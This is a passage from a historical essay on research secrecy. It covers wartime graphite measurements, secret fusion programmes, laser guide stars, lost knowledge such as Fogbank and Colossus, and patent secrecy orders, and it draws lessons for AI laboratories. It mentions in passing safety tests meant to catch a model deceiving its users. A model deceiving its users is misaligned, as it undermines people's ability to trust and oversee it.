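The second attempt to restrict publication on fission worked. After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on the subject, but Americans carried on. In February 1940, Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own reactor calculations. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner did not realise it. When Szilard asked the government's uranium committee for rules, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

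In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that reported the first step of Turner's route. Its authors hadn't seen the connection either. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that journal editors send him any paper on fission. His committee would decide whether to approve it for publication or circulate it only to a few people. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates. Within weeks the plan covered all American fission research, and the government had played no part in it.

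Breit had two advantages over Szilard. The German army was overrunning France, so few people still needed convincing, and Breit's plan protected the authors' credit. Szilard had also worried about credit, and had proposed paying young physicists extra for papers they couldn't publish.

### The graphite measurement

The most famous paper that American physicists withheld concerned graphite. Neutrons leave a split uranium atom at high speed, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare type of uranium that keeps a reactor going. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons without absorbing many. The two main candidates were heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Nobody knew whether carbon absorbed too many neutrons.

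Physicists express how readily an atom absorbs neutrons as a target area, measured in barns. The German physicist Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon reactor could work only if carbon's figure was below 7.8 millibarns (thousandths of a barn). In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson tested four tons of graphite at Columbia and got 3.0 millibarns. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper, but the senior physicist overseeing the group eventually asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg got 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. German physicists went on to use heavy water and never had enough of it.

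Weart writes that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Columbia had published, and adds that Soviet, French and British scientists also passed over carbon. Mark and Scher quote an official American history of classification that makes a similar claim about Germany. Aschenbrenner goes furthest, saying in *Situational Awareness* that the switch to heavy water doomed the German bomb effort, and he uses the story to argue that AI laboratories should guard their secrets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, says only in *New report* (2015) that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation.

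Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the idea that a mistaken measurement led Germany to give up graphite. They went back to the wartime reports and recalculated the results. Bothe had let neutrons spread through a sphere of tightly packed graphite bricks and measured how far they got, which was about 36 centimetres. The absorption then follows from a formula:

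σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, σₛ is how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, and *L* is the distance. If neutrons don't get far, the material must be absorbing many of them. Bothe calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns for the graphite as a whole. To find how much of that came from impurities, he burned some graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for 1.7. He attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon.

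There were two errors in this. First, physicists in both countries relied on an inaccurate American measurement of σₛ from 1935, using about 4 barns instead of the modern value of 4.93, which inflated Bothe's total by about a fifth. Second, the ash was missing most of the boron, much of which had escaped as gas when the graphite burned. A boron atom absorbs around 200,000 times as many neutrons as a carbon atom, so the seven boron atoms per million in Bothe's graphite absorbed more neutrons than all the carbon. The true figure for carbon is about 3.2.

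Fermi had done the same ash test less than two weeks before Bothe, and was also surprised by how little the ash absorbed. Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping. A physicist at another graphite company, which had measured the impurities for him, rejected the idea for much the same reason Bothe had ruled out boron.

In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen also found the boron in Bothe's graphite. The German army acknowledged the impurity in its review of February 1942 but said that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. That was roughly true for Germany, whose best graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi considered. The manufacturer had relied on American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers badly needed coke of any kind.

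The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure coke from one Pennsylvania oil company. In May 1942 a test pile made with it came very close to working, as each generation of neutrons produced a next generation 99.5% as large. The government then took over the production capacity of the country's largest graphite manufacturer, which ran its furnaces hotter and for twice as long. Fermi's reactor started up on 2 December. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany's choice of heavy water was a rational response to its shortages.

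This is convincing about the materials, but secrecy may still have mattered a little. If Columbia had published its figure of 3.0, Bothe would have had a strong reason to suspect his graphite in January 1941, and the army might have thought better coke worth paying for, though the Germans would still have had to obtain it. But that figure was close to the truth largely by accident, and Fermi's group got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

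German secrecy may have done as much as American secrecy to keep the mistake from being corrected. The army distributed its physicists' reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. With that result and the better scattering figure he used in 1944, he could have calculated a value of 5.0 for carbon, almost exactly what the Americans were using. This poses a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal to divide up research at AI laboratories in much the same way.

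The secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist to the American work. In the summer of 1940, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits on its own. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books describes the paper as directly relevant to hundreds of nuclear physicists, but no American responded. In 1942 Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme. Soviet spies were reporting on the Allied work too, so it's hard to say how much his letter mattered. Still, Breit's committee could hide American physicists' findings without being able to hide that they had stopped publishing. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one topic gives its rivals the same kind of clue.

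### Three secret fusion programmes

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as happens in the Sun. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost electrons, and it cools if it touches the walls of its container. Physicists therefore try to hold it with magnetic fields. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union worked on this in secret in the early 1950s. The American and Soviet governments were interested mainly because a fusion reactor could also make material for bombs.

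*On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) describes the Soviet fusion programme. For a time, even top secret reports called plasma "goo", temperature "altitude" and a magnetic field a "jet", so hot plasma in a magnetic field became "high-altitude goo in a jet". Vitaly Shafranov joined the programme as a theorist in February 1952, after Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had written its founding reports. He read those reports only after they were declassified in 1958, and found them extremely rich.

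The three countries repeatedly had the same ideas:

- **The ring.** Plasma leaks out of the ends of a straight tube, so physicists bent the tube into a ring. George Thomson and Moses Blackman patented a ring-shaped reactor in Britain in 1946. Sakharov and Tamm designed one in 1950, and Lyman Spitzer at Princeton invented another in 1951.
- **The mirror.** American and Soviet physicists separately thought of keeping the tube straight and strengthening the magnetic field at both ends, so that it would reflect particles back inside.
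- **The pinch.** An electric current through a plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. In theory, doubling the current makes the plasma four times as hot, and all three programmes tried this.

The pinch was a disappointment everywhere because the column of plasma is unstable. If the column bends slightly, the magnetic field strengthens on the inside of the bend and pushes the column further out. A second magnetic field along the column helps steady it. Shafranov and Mikhail Leontovich worked on the theory of this stabilizing field in about 1952, and Roy Bickerton had the idea in Britain in 1955.

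The programmes also repeated a mistake. In July 1952 a Soviet pinch started to produce neutrons, which are a sign of fusion. The programme's head, Lev Artsimovich, insisted on thorough checks, and excitement faded when it became clear that the instability was keeping the plasma from getting hotter. In January 1958 the British announced that ZETA, a large machine at their Harwell laboratory, had heated plasma to about 3.5 million degrees. The laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain that ZETA's neutrons came from fusion, but they did not.

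The British had some warning before they made this mistake, so secrecy alone does not explain it. The Soviet team had been through something similar more than five years earlier, and the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, Igor Kurchatov, had lectured at Harwell about Soviet pinch experiments in April 1956. An American physicist had also openly discussed neutrons from pinches at a conference in 1957.

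Kurchatov gave his lecture while visiting Britain with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. *60 years ago*, published by ITER, the international project to build a large fusion reactor, quotes the writer Robin Herman, who says the Soviet and Western programmes shared "a parallel history of frustration". According to ITER, the 300 physicists in the audience discovered that Soviet scientists had been doing very similar research, though they heard no great revelation. Three weeks later, according to Hansard (1956), the record of Parliament, the British minister R. A. Butler told the Commons that the lecture did not call for any special acceleration of declassification.

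Britain and the United States fully declassified fusion power research only in 1958, at the start of a United Nations conference in Geneva. The conference had 109 fusion papers, including 65 American, 14 Soviet and 9 British, according to IAEA (2008), a booklet by the International Atomic Energy Agency for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The American delegation said that ideas about fusion power should never again be "born classified", as they had been under the rule for nuclear weapons information. Artsimovich told the conference that discussing the results internationally mattered more than the results themselves, which had not brought anyone much closer to the goal.

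Openness brought new people into fusion research. Eduard Hintz, a young physicist from Aachen, drove to Geneva with three colleagues, partly at their own expense. They were completely new to the field, and the papers they heard supported the experiment they were planning. Three years later they had their own results to present.

Openness also let outsiders check surprising claims. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that their ring-shaped machine, T-3, had reached about ten million degrees. Many foreign colleagues didn't believe it, so Artsimovich invited a British team to measure the temperature with its own laser equipment. The team confirmed the result in 1969, and within about a year laboratories in several countries had switched to the Soviet design, the tokamak. A secret programme that made the same discovery would have had trouble convincing anyone else.

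Some of the duplication was useful, though. The three programmes had developed three different kinds of ring, and nobody could have known in 1951 which was best. In 1958 Kurchatov liked Spitzer's version so much that he pressed his staff to build one and stop work on T-3. Shafranov and a colleague had to argue for finishing the tokamak. If the three countries had shared everything from the beginning, they might have committed early to an inferior design.

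Nobody seems to have calculated how much secrecy delayed fusion research. The organised American and Soviet programmes were secret for about seven years, and in that time the three countries each ran into the same instability separately. But progress stayed slow for most of the decade after Geneva, because plasma kept escaping for reasons no one understood. Secrecy therefore probably delayed fusion by a few years at most.

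### Laser guide stars

Air bends starlight unevenly, which makes stars twinkle and blurs the view through a telescope. According to Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), a ten-metre telescope could in theory see detail 50 times finer than even the steadiest air allows. In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed a remedy, now called adaptive optics. A sensor measures how the air is distorting the light from a bright star close to the target, and a flexible mirror changes shape hundreds of times a second to cancel the distortion.

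But most targets have no bright star nearby, so in visible light the method could fully correct less than 1% of the sky. In 1981 Julius Feinleib, who worked for a small optics company, suggested in a classified proposal that astronomers could make an artificial star with a laser. Air molecules a few kilometres up would scatter some of the beam back to the telescope. Light from such a low point doesn't pass through quite the same air as starlight, so in 1982 the physicist Will Happer proposed tuning the laser to light up a layer of sodium atoms at 90 to 100 kilometres. Some people at the secret meeting where he presented the idea regretted that they couldn't tell astronomers.

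The military wanted the technique for photographing satellites and, as SPIE's *Did adaptive optics end the Cold War?* explains, for aiming laser weapons at missiles. In 1983 Robert Fugate's team at an Air Force base in New Mexico pointed a laser next to the North Star and found that the distortion in the two sources of light matched closely. In February 1989 the team used a laser star to correct a telescope's view continuously, which made images about ten times sharper. A third military group did something similar with ultraviolet light in 1989 and 1990, according to a letter by David Sandler in Physics Today's *Adaptive Optics*.

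The French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published the idea in 1985. In January 1987 Laird Thompson and Chester Gardner of the University of Illinois created a laser star over Hawaii, but their beam was too poorly focused for them to measure anything. Their funding then lapsed for two years. In 1991 Thompson was still trying to make the kind of measurement Fugate had made in 1983.

In May 1991 Fugate told nearly 400 people at an astronomy meeting in Seattle that "laser guide star adaptive optics works". The Air Force historian Robert Duffner reports in *Revolutionary Imaging* that the audience was stunned to learn the research had been going on since 1982. The military released it partly because its own researchers could see that astronomers were about to repeat the work at public expense. The Cold War was also ending, and the missile defence programme had cancelled its ground-based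 laser. Even then, declassification took about a year.

The best estimate of how long further secrecy would have delayed astronomers comes from Thompson, one of the people who repeated the military's work. In *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy*, he writes that the military had the idea about four years before the French, and that one of its systems was nearly identical to those astronomers had designed. He guesses that declassification would give astronomers full systems five to ten years earlier than they had expected.

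By a rough estimate, astronomers had already lost at least two years by 1991, because Fugate's team had a complete working system in 1989. If the military had published its first measurement in 1983, astronomers could have started more than seven years earlier, though suitable lasers and mirrors would still have taken time to develop. About five years seems a reasonable guess for the time lost.

The duplicated work was much smaller, because hardly anyone had the money for it. Thompson and Gardner's project was the main case, and it went unfunded for two of its four years. Astronomers had known about the idea since 1985, so secrecy mainly deprived them of proof that it worked. Fritz Merkle of the European Southern Observatory, which was developing adaptive optics for its telescopes in Chile, said that laser stars became a higher priority there once the declassified results had shown they were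 feasible. Counting only repeated experiments would therefore miss most of the harm from secrecy.

The benefit of secrecy is harder to see. Foreign governments could read Foy and Labeyrie's paper as easily as astronomers could, so the idea stayed secret for only four years. The United States also never built the weapon.

### Why some of these secrets lasted longer

| Finding | Who had it first | Who had it next | Interval |
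|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor could work with a suitable moderator | French, German, Soviet and American groups, June 1939 to February 1940 | – | Under a year |
| Carbon absorbs few enough neutrons | Columbia, April 1940 | Germany had not confirmed it by February 1942 | At least 22 months |
| A ring-shaped fusion reactor | Britain, 1946 | Soviet Union, 1950 | 4 years |
| Laser guide stars | US military, 1981 | French astronomers, 1985 | 4 years |
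| A working measurement with a laser guide star | US military, 1983 | Astronomers had not managed it by May 1991 | Over 7 years |

Outsiders came up with all the ideas here within about four years, much as they did in cryptography. They couldn't make the laser measurement until later because it required expensive equipment. The Germans were also short of materials, but they had made a mistake too, and hardly anyone could correct it. Bothe couldn't compare his figure with Fermi's, and his own side's rules kept him from seeing Hanle's.

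Wartime secrecy about graphite is a poor model for most AI safety research. The Allies were better off if German physicists misunderstood graphite's use in reactors, but few people gain when a rival doesn't know, for example, that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways.

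## Knowledge lost inside secret programmes

A secret programme can lose knowledge so completely that even its own cleared staff can't use it. In the earlier cases, the people who kept a secret could still use it. GCHQ, for example, hid public-key encryption for more than twenty years but still knew how it worked.

Secrecy makes knowledge more likely to be lost because only a few people hold it, and it can disappear when they retire. Managers put less in writing, and they lock up or burn some of what they write. Compartmentalisation stops colleagues from learning from each other, which is why Walther Bothe never heard about the boron in his graphite. No university library or rival firm has a copy to replace one that the programme loses.

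Secrecy made it hard for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, to reconstruct even its own wartime administrative history. According to Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973), staff did much of their early business orally to keep it secret, and destroyed other data to protect the bomb. Edith Truslow, who wrote the history, could fill the gaps because many of the founders were still working there in 1946.

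### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then shut the production plant in the 1990s and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, started refurbishing the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

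*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) no longer knew how to make the material Fogbank, because it had kept few records and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. NNSA recognised this danger at the outset. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look for a substitute material.

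NNSA did not properly carry out any of its plans for Fogbank. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA stopped funding the pilot work in 2003 to pay for other warheads, and resumed it only in 2004. It dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that, having made Fogbank before, it could make it again. NNSA had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead that this assumption is often wrong.

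In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited

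A Los Alamos journal explained the technical failure in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret Nobody Can* recounts that engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and that their product was purer than the original. But the warhead needed one of the original's impurities, so the engineers changed the process to put it back. NNSA recertified production in 2008.

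The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s did not know that the impurity was essential, so they could not have written that down. They had produced the right material by following their usual routine.

NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe in a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said that restarting production of any complex material brings problems, but admitted that the retirements had made the job harder. The two accounts could both be true, since NNSA may have had a written recipe but lacked knowledge that the recipe left out.

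### Tacit knowledge and "uninventing" the bomb

Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on through practice and contact, without fully writing it down. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes the distinction from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh, who give the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions.

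In a 1995 article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi used the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to challenge the common belief that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. They accept that explicit knowledge will survive anything short of social catastrophe if enough people have copies, but argue that tacit knowledge is lost when the people who hold it die without training successors. If designing a bomb takes a lot of tacit knowledge, a country that stopped for perhaps two generations would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old documents.

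Part of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. By early 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner thought designing it would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

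MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. By then the designers had programs of up to a million lines running on the world's fastest computers, but they said they still relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer with the right scientific background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that there were about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

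With so few designers, each departure matters. In *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, Fialka describes the retirement of John Richter, who was credited with designing 42 warheads, nearly as many as the 45 China had built and tested in its entire history.

The interviewees also recalled the three years from 1958 when the United States stopped nuclear testing. Some senior staff left, and younger ones came to trust the computer programs more than they should have. One interviewee said people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons.

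Some of these witnesses were campaigning against a permanent test ban, and a designer who stresses the importance of judgement is also defending his job. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and use the spread of the bomb as evidence that doesn't depend on designers' accounts of themselves. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists, who were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British also took longer than the Americans, although several of their scientists had worked on the original.

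The Soviet case is less clear than it seems, because the Soviet Union, devastated by war, spent much of the four years producing plutonium. It still counts against Aschenbrenner's claim that the United States would have no advantage over China if its AI secrets leaked, because someone who steals a description may need years to develop the skill to use it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument in three ways. Anyone who tries again will know that the bomb is possible, which the first designers did not. They can learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power and other industries. And a crude weapon might need much less skill than the ones the laboratories build. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore think that lost skill would slow rearmament, but that governments would still need to control the materials and change what states want. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie,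 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in a broader plan for dismantling weapons programmes.

Their argument is more about practice than secrecy, but secrecy makes both explicit and tacit knowledge easier to lose. Explicit knowledge is safe only if many people have copies, which classification is designed to prevent. Classification also limits who can learn tacit knowledge, because nobody outside a few laboratories can legally practise the work.

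The people with this knowledge also keep existing weapons safe, so losing it has a downside even for those who want fewer nuclear weapons. Warheads change as they age, and somebody has to judge whether each change matters. Twenty-two current and retired leaders of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss its future. They worried that without testing, too many people would be willing to certify weapons on little or no data.

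### Compartments in the Soviet bioweapons programme

*Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by the weapons proliferation researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes similar problems in the Soviet biological weapons programme, drawing on interviews with scientists who worked there. The programme violated the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, so it had to be hidden from foreign governments and from many of its own employees. Managers gave staff cover stories and divided the work among institutes whose scientists often did not know what the others were doing.

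She argues that this made it hard to build up and pass on skill. A scientist with a problem could not easily find out whether someone at another institute had already solved it. Written procedures did not make up for the lack of contact. When the programme moved production of one weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the plant had the instructions but still needed years of further work and help from specialists from other sites.

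In this case the compartments probably made the world safer. A vaccine programme for the same diseases would suffer in the same way if a government organised it like this, because the obstacles don't depend on whether the work is good or bad.

Secrecy does not require compartments, though. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings where cleared scientists could discuss the whole project, although the army preferred to tell each person only what they needed to know. The laboratory still has ways to share work among cleared staff. In the early 2020s its scientists wrote 46 papers on Manhattan Project experiments for a classified journal, and Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that 23 of them also appeared in an open one. Cleared colleagues can read the other 23, but nobody else can check them or keep a copy.

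### What survived from Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, lost machines that outsiders later had to rebuild. It also kept its statistical methods secret, and others reinvented some of them.

The best-known machine is Colossus, which helped to break the teleprinter cipher used by the German high command. Tommy Flowers and his team of Post Office engineers built it, and the first one started work at Bletchley in early 1944. It was one of the first large electronic computing machines, and ten were running by the end of the war. The authorities had most of them taken apart soon afterwards. GCHQ kept two and used them for some years before scrapping them too. Flowers burned the drawings under orders.

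In the 1990s the engineer Tony Sale set out to build a working copy of Colossus, the wartime codebreaking machine. He had eight wartime photographs, some scraps of circuit diagrams that engineers had kept against the rules, and help from the engineers themselves, who were by then old. Arnold Lynch, who had designed the machine's optical tape reader, helped to design the reader again. In the mid-1990s the United States released wartime reports on the codebreaking by American liaison officers, so Sale could read about work whose British records were still secret. His team had a basic version running in 1996 and finished the machine in 2007.

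Flowers's drawings are a clear case of knowledge destroyed for the sake of secrecy, rather than through carelessness or for lack of money or storage. The rebuild succeeded because some people had broken the rules, some of the people involved were still alive, and another government had its own files. If the rebuild had started ten or fifteen years later, most of the engineers would have been dead.

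The statistical methods survived better because the people who remembered them went on to other jobs. Alan Turing needed to decide whether two enciphered messages came from nearly the same machine setting. If they did and a clerk lined them up correctly, the letters would match about once in 17 places, as they do in ordinary German text. Otherwise they would match about once in 26. Each match therefore multiplies the odds of a correct alignment by 26/17, or about 1.53, and each mismatch multiplies them by (16/17) ÷ (25/26), or about 0.98.

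Multiplying hundreds of such numbers by hand is tedious, so Turing used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. He measured evidence in decibans, where ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. A match adds about 1.85 decibans and a mismatch subtracts about 0.093. If 100 pairs of letters include eight matches, the total is 8 × 1.85 − 92 × 0.093, or about 6.2 decibans, which multiplies the odds that the alignment is correct by roughly four. A clerk could keep adding until the total was high enough to accept the alignment or low enough to reject it.

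Statisticians now call this kind of procedure sequential analysis and usually credit it to Abraham Wald, who developed it independently in New York in 1943. Wald's work was also secret at first because it was useful for testing military supplies, so neither group could have learned of the other's work. Wald published after the war, but Turing never could. Turing's assistant Jack Good published a book on weighing evidence in 1950 without saying that the ideas came from codebreaking, and he did not describe Turing's part openly until 1979.

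Britain took decades to release the official documents. It released photographs of Colossus in 1975 but withheld the main technical report on the teleprinter work, written in 1945, until 2000. Two of Turing's wartime papers on probability and codebreaking came out in 2012, nearly sixty years after his death, by which time they interested historians far more than statisticians.

Some of this secrecy may have had a reason, since other countries went on using cipher machines after the war and Britain would not have wanted to reveal what it could break. That reason gets weaker with every decade, and it never required burning the drawings, which GCHQ could have locked in a safe.

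### How much of the loss secrecy explains

Organisations lose knowledge even without secrecy. The Saturn V rocket, which took astronauts to the Moon, was a public project, and NASA still has its drawings on microfilm. Around 2012, a group of young NASA engineers took apart one of the rocket's main engines to learn how it worked. They found that the original welders and mechanics had made adjustments by hand that did not appear in the drawings, so NASA had lost much the same kind of knowledge as the makers of Fogbank.

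Ordinary companies have this problem too. *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), an editor's column in a magazine for programmers, compares Fogbank with software projects whose teams have broken up. The documents never contain everything the original team knew.

GAO blames the problems with Fogbank on bad management and doesn't mention secrecy as a cause. It notes that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that NNSA only had to give the job some emphasis. Both organisations were arguing against new warheads, which gave them a reason to play down the loss of skill, but GAO had no such motive.

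Secrecy probably explains a small part of the loss of knowledge about Fogbank, mainly because it left nobody outside the programme to ask. Without classification, the plant would still have closed and the staff retired. A chemist elsewhere might have published a study of the material and noticed the impurity, but a material with a single military customer might not have attracted any outside interest.

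Good records are not enough to preserve knowledge either. Rocky Flats in Colorado made the plutonium cores of most American warheads from 1952 to 1989 and documented its work throughout. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the records were boxed up in a vault after the plant shut and nearly forgotten. Secrecy kept outsiders from finding them, but the laboratory's own staff had access and had not looked for them.

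Secrecy explains nearly all of the knowledge lost from Colossus, because the records were destroyed to protect the secret. It also explains much of the loss in the Soviet programme, where managers created the compartments to hide the work. The comparison with the Saturn V suggests that tacit knowledge disappears in open and secret projects alike when people stop practising. Openness mostly protects explicit knowledge, by leaving copies in many places, but it also lets former staff use and teach their skills elsewhere.

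### What an AI laboratory could lose

Some AI safety work depends on tacit skill. An experienced researcher may be able to tell whether an odd test result shows that a model is deceiving its users or only that the test is badly written, and a new colleague learns this mostly by working alongside her. AI researchers change jobs often. At present, someone who leaves one company can usually use her general skills at another, so the field keeps them. If the government classified her work, she could use what she learned there only in another cleared job. Aschenbrenner's proposal to make leaving harder would keep people in place longer but also stop them from training anyone elsewhere.

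More of the knowledge in AI work is explicit than in the making of Fogbank. A laboratory can copy its code, training data, logs and finished models exactly, whereas weapons makers use materials whose batches are "never quite the same", according to a weapons-laboratory report that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote. Suppose a company cleans up its training data and finds that the next model no longer refuses dangerous requests reliably. Something in the old data mattered, as the impurity in Fogbank did. If the company has kept the old data and the old model, its engineers can restore the removed data piece by piece until they find what it was. NNSA could not repeat the 1980s production of Fogbank to run this kind of test.

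Recovering classified research later depends on someone keeping the files. A rule that confines them to a few secure computers, or requires staff to delete them when a project ends, would recreate the conditions in which Britain lost the Colossus drawings. Requiring copies in a second cleared archive would cost little and reduce the risk of losing them.

Exact copies also carry a risk. A laboratory can keep running a safety test and getting scores from it for years after the people who wrote it have left. They may have known that the test misses certain kinds of deception but never written that down. Their successors could then trust the scores too much, as the younger weapons designers trusted their computer programs after 1958, and outsiders who might have noticed the flaw would not be allowed to see the test.

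## Statistical studies of secrecy orders, disclosure rules and restricted access

A case history can't show what would have happened without secrecy. NNSA might have forgotten how to make Fogbank anyway, and astronomers might have been slow to build laser stars even with the military's results. Economists have tried to estimate the effect of secrecy by comparing large numbers of similar findings, some of which stayed secret longer than others. Most study patents, because patent offices record who invented what and when.

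Statistical studies of secrecy usually measure follow-on research by counting citations. Each patent lists earlier patents that it resembles, so an invention that many later patents cite probably led to a lot of further work. In the 1940s patent examiners added most of these citations, so a citation from that period shows that two inventions are closely related, but not that the second inventor had read about the first.

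### The secrecy orders of the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress allowed the patent office to impose secrecy on any application whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence. These wartime orders had no end date, and inventors could not appeal. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, describes how officials chose the applications. Patent examiners sent possible cases to a review office, where staff from four agencies read them. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

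Officials issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. In the peak years, the orders covered more than half of the applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The patent office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions. Gross excludes the Manhattan Project's patents from his study.

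Officials picked the important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would misleadingly suggest that secrecy is good for research. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year.

Gross avoids this problem by using the shared end date. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, whatever the merits of the inventions. He therefore compares the gap in citations between secret and open patents filed in 1940 with the same gap for 1945. He also uses a second comparison group of about 13,000 patents that officials reviewed and left open. Secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on applications filed in 1940, roughly doubling it, but added almost nothing for those filed in 1945.

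The clearest results are for inventors and firms that had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Among their 1940 applications, the secret ones were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than the ones officials had reviewed and left open. Among their 1945 applications, the secret ones were 6.4 points more likely to be cited, as we'd expect of important inventions that secrecy had barely delayed. From the difference, Gross estimates that long secrecy lowered the chance of citation by 12.9 points compared with short secrecy. About 86% of all these patents were eventually cited, so this is a reduction of about 15%.

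Counting all citations gives a bigger figure. Secret patents from 1945 received about 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940, so long secrecy reduced an invention's citations by about 40%. Gross puts more weight on simpler tests of whether a patent reached a given number of citations. In those tests, secrecy mainly affected whether an invention got even one or two citations, and he found no effect on whether it got many.

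Gross found no effect for all patents together, or for those of the research office's contractors, who could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted suppliers. An effect found only among non-contractors deserves some suspicion, but Gross had a good reason to separate the groups, and a different measure gave a similar result. He took 561 words that first appeared in the titles of non-contractors' wartime patents and counted how many later titles used them. Words from patents with long secrecy appeared in fewer later titles than words from patents with short secrecy, though few of the 561 words came from secret patents.

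Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the difference faded after that. Inventors therefore seem to have lost an early round of follow-on work and later returned to the subject.

The main weakness is that American patents didn't print citations until February 1947, so Gross can't count follow-on patents granted before then. This should affect secret and open patents of the same age about equally, but it means the data mostly miss the war years, when secrecy was in force. Officials' standards may also have changed, since they imposed secrecy on about 25% of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945. If they had become less selective, the 1945 patents would have been less important on average, and Gross would have underestimated the harm.

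### Firms that left the field

Gross also studied how the orders affected the firms that received them. He compared each firm's patenting in a field during the 1930s with its patenting there after the war, to see whether firms with a larger share of secret applications were more likely to abandon the field.

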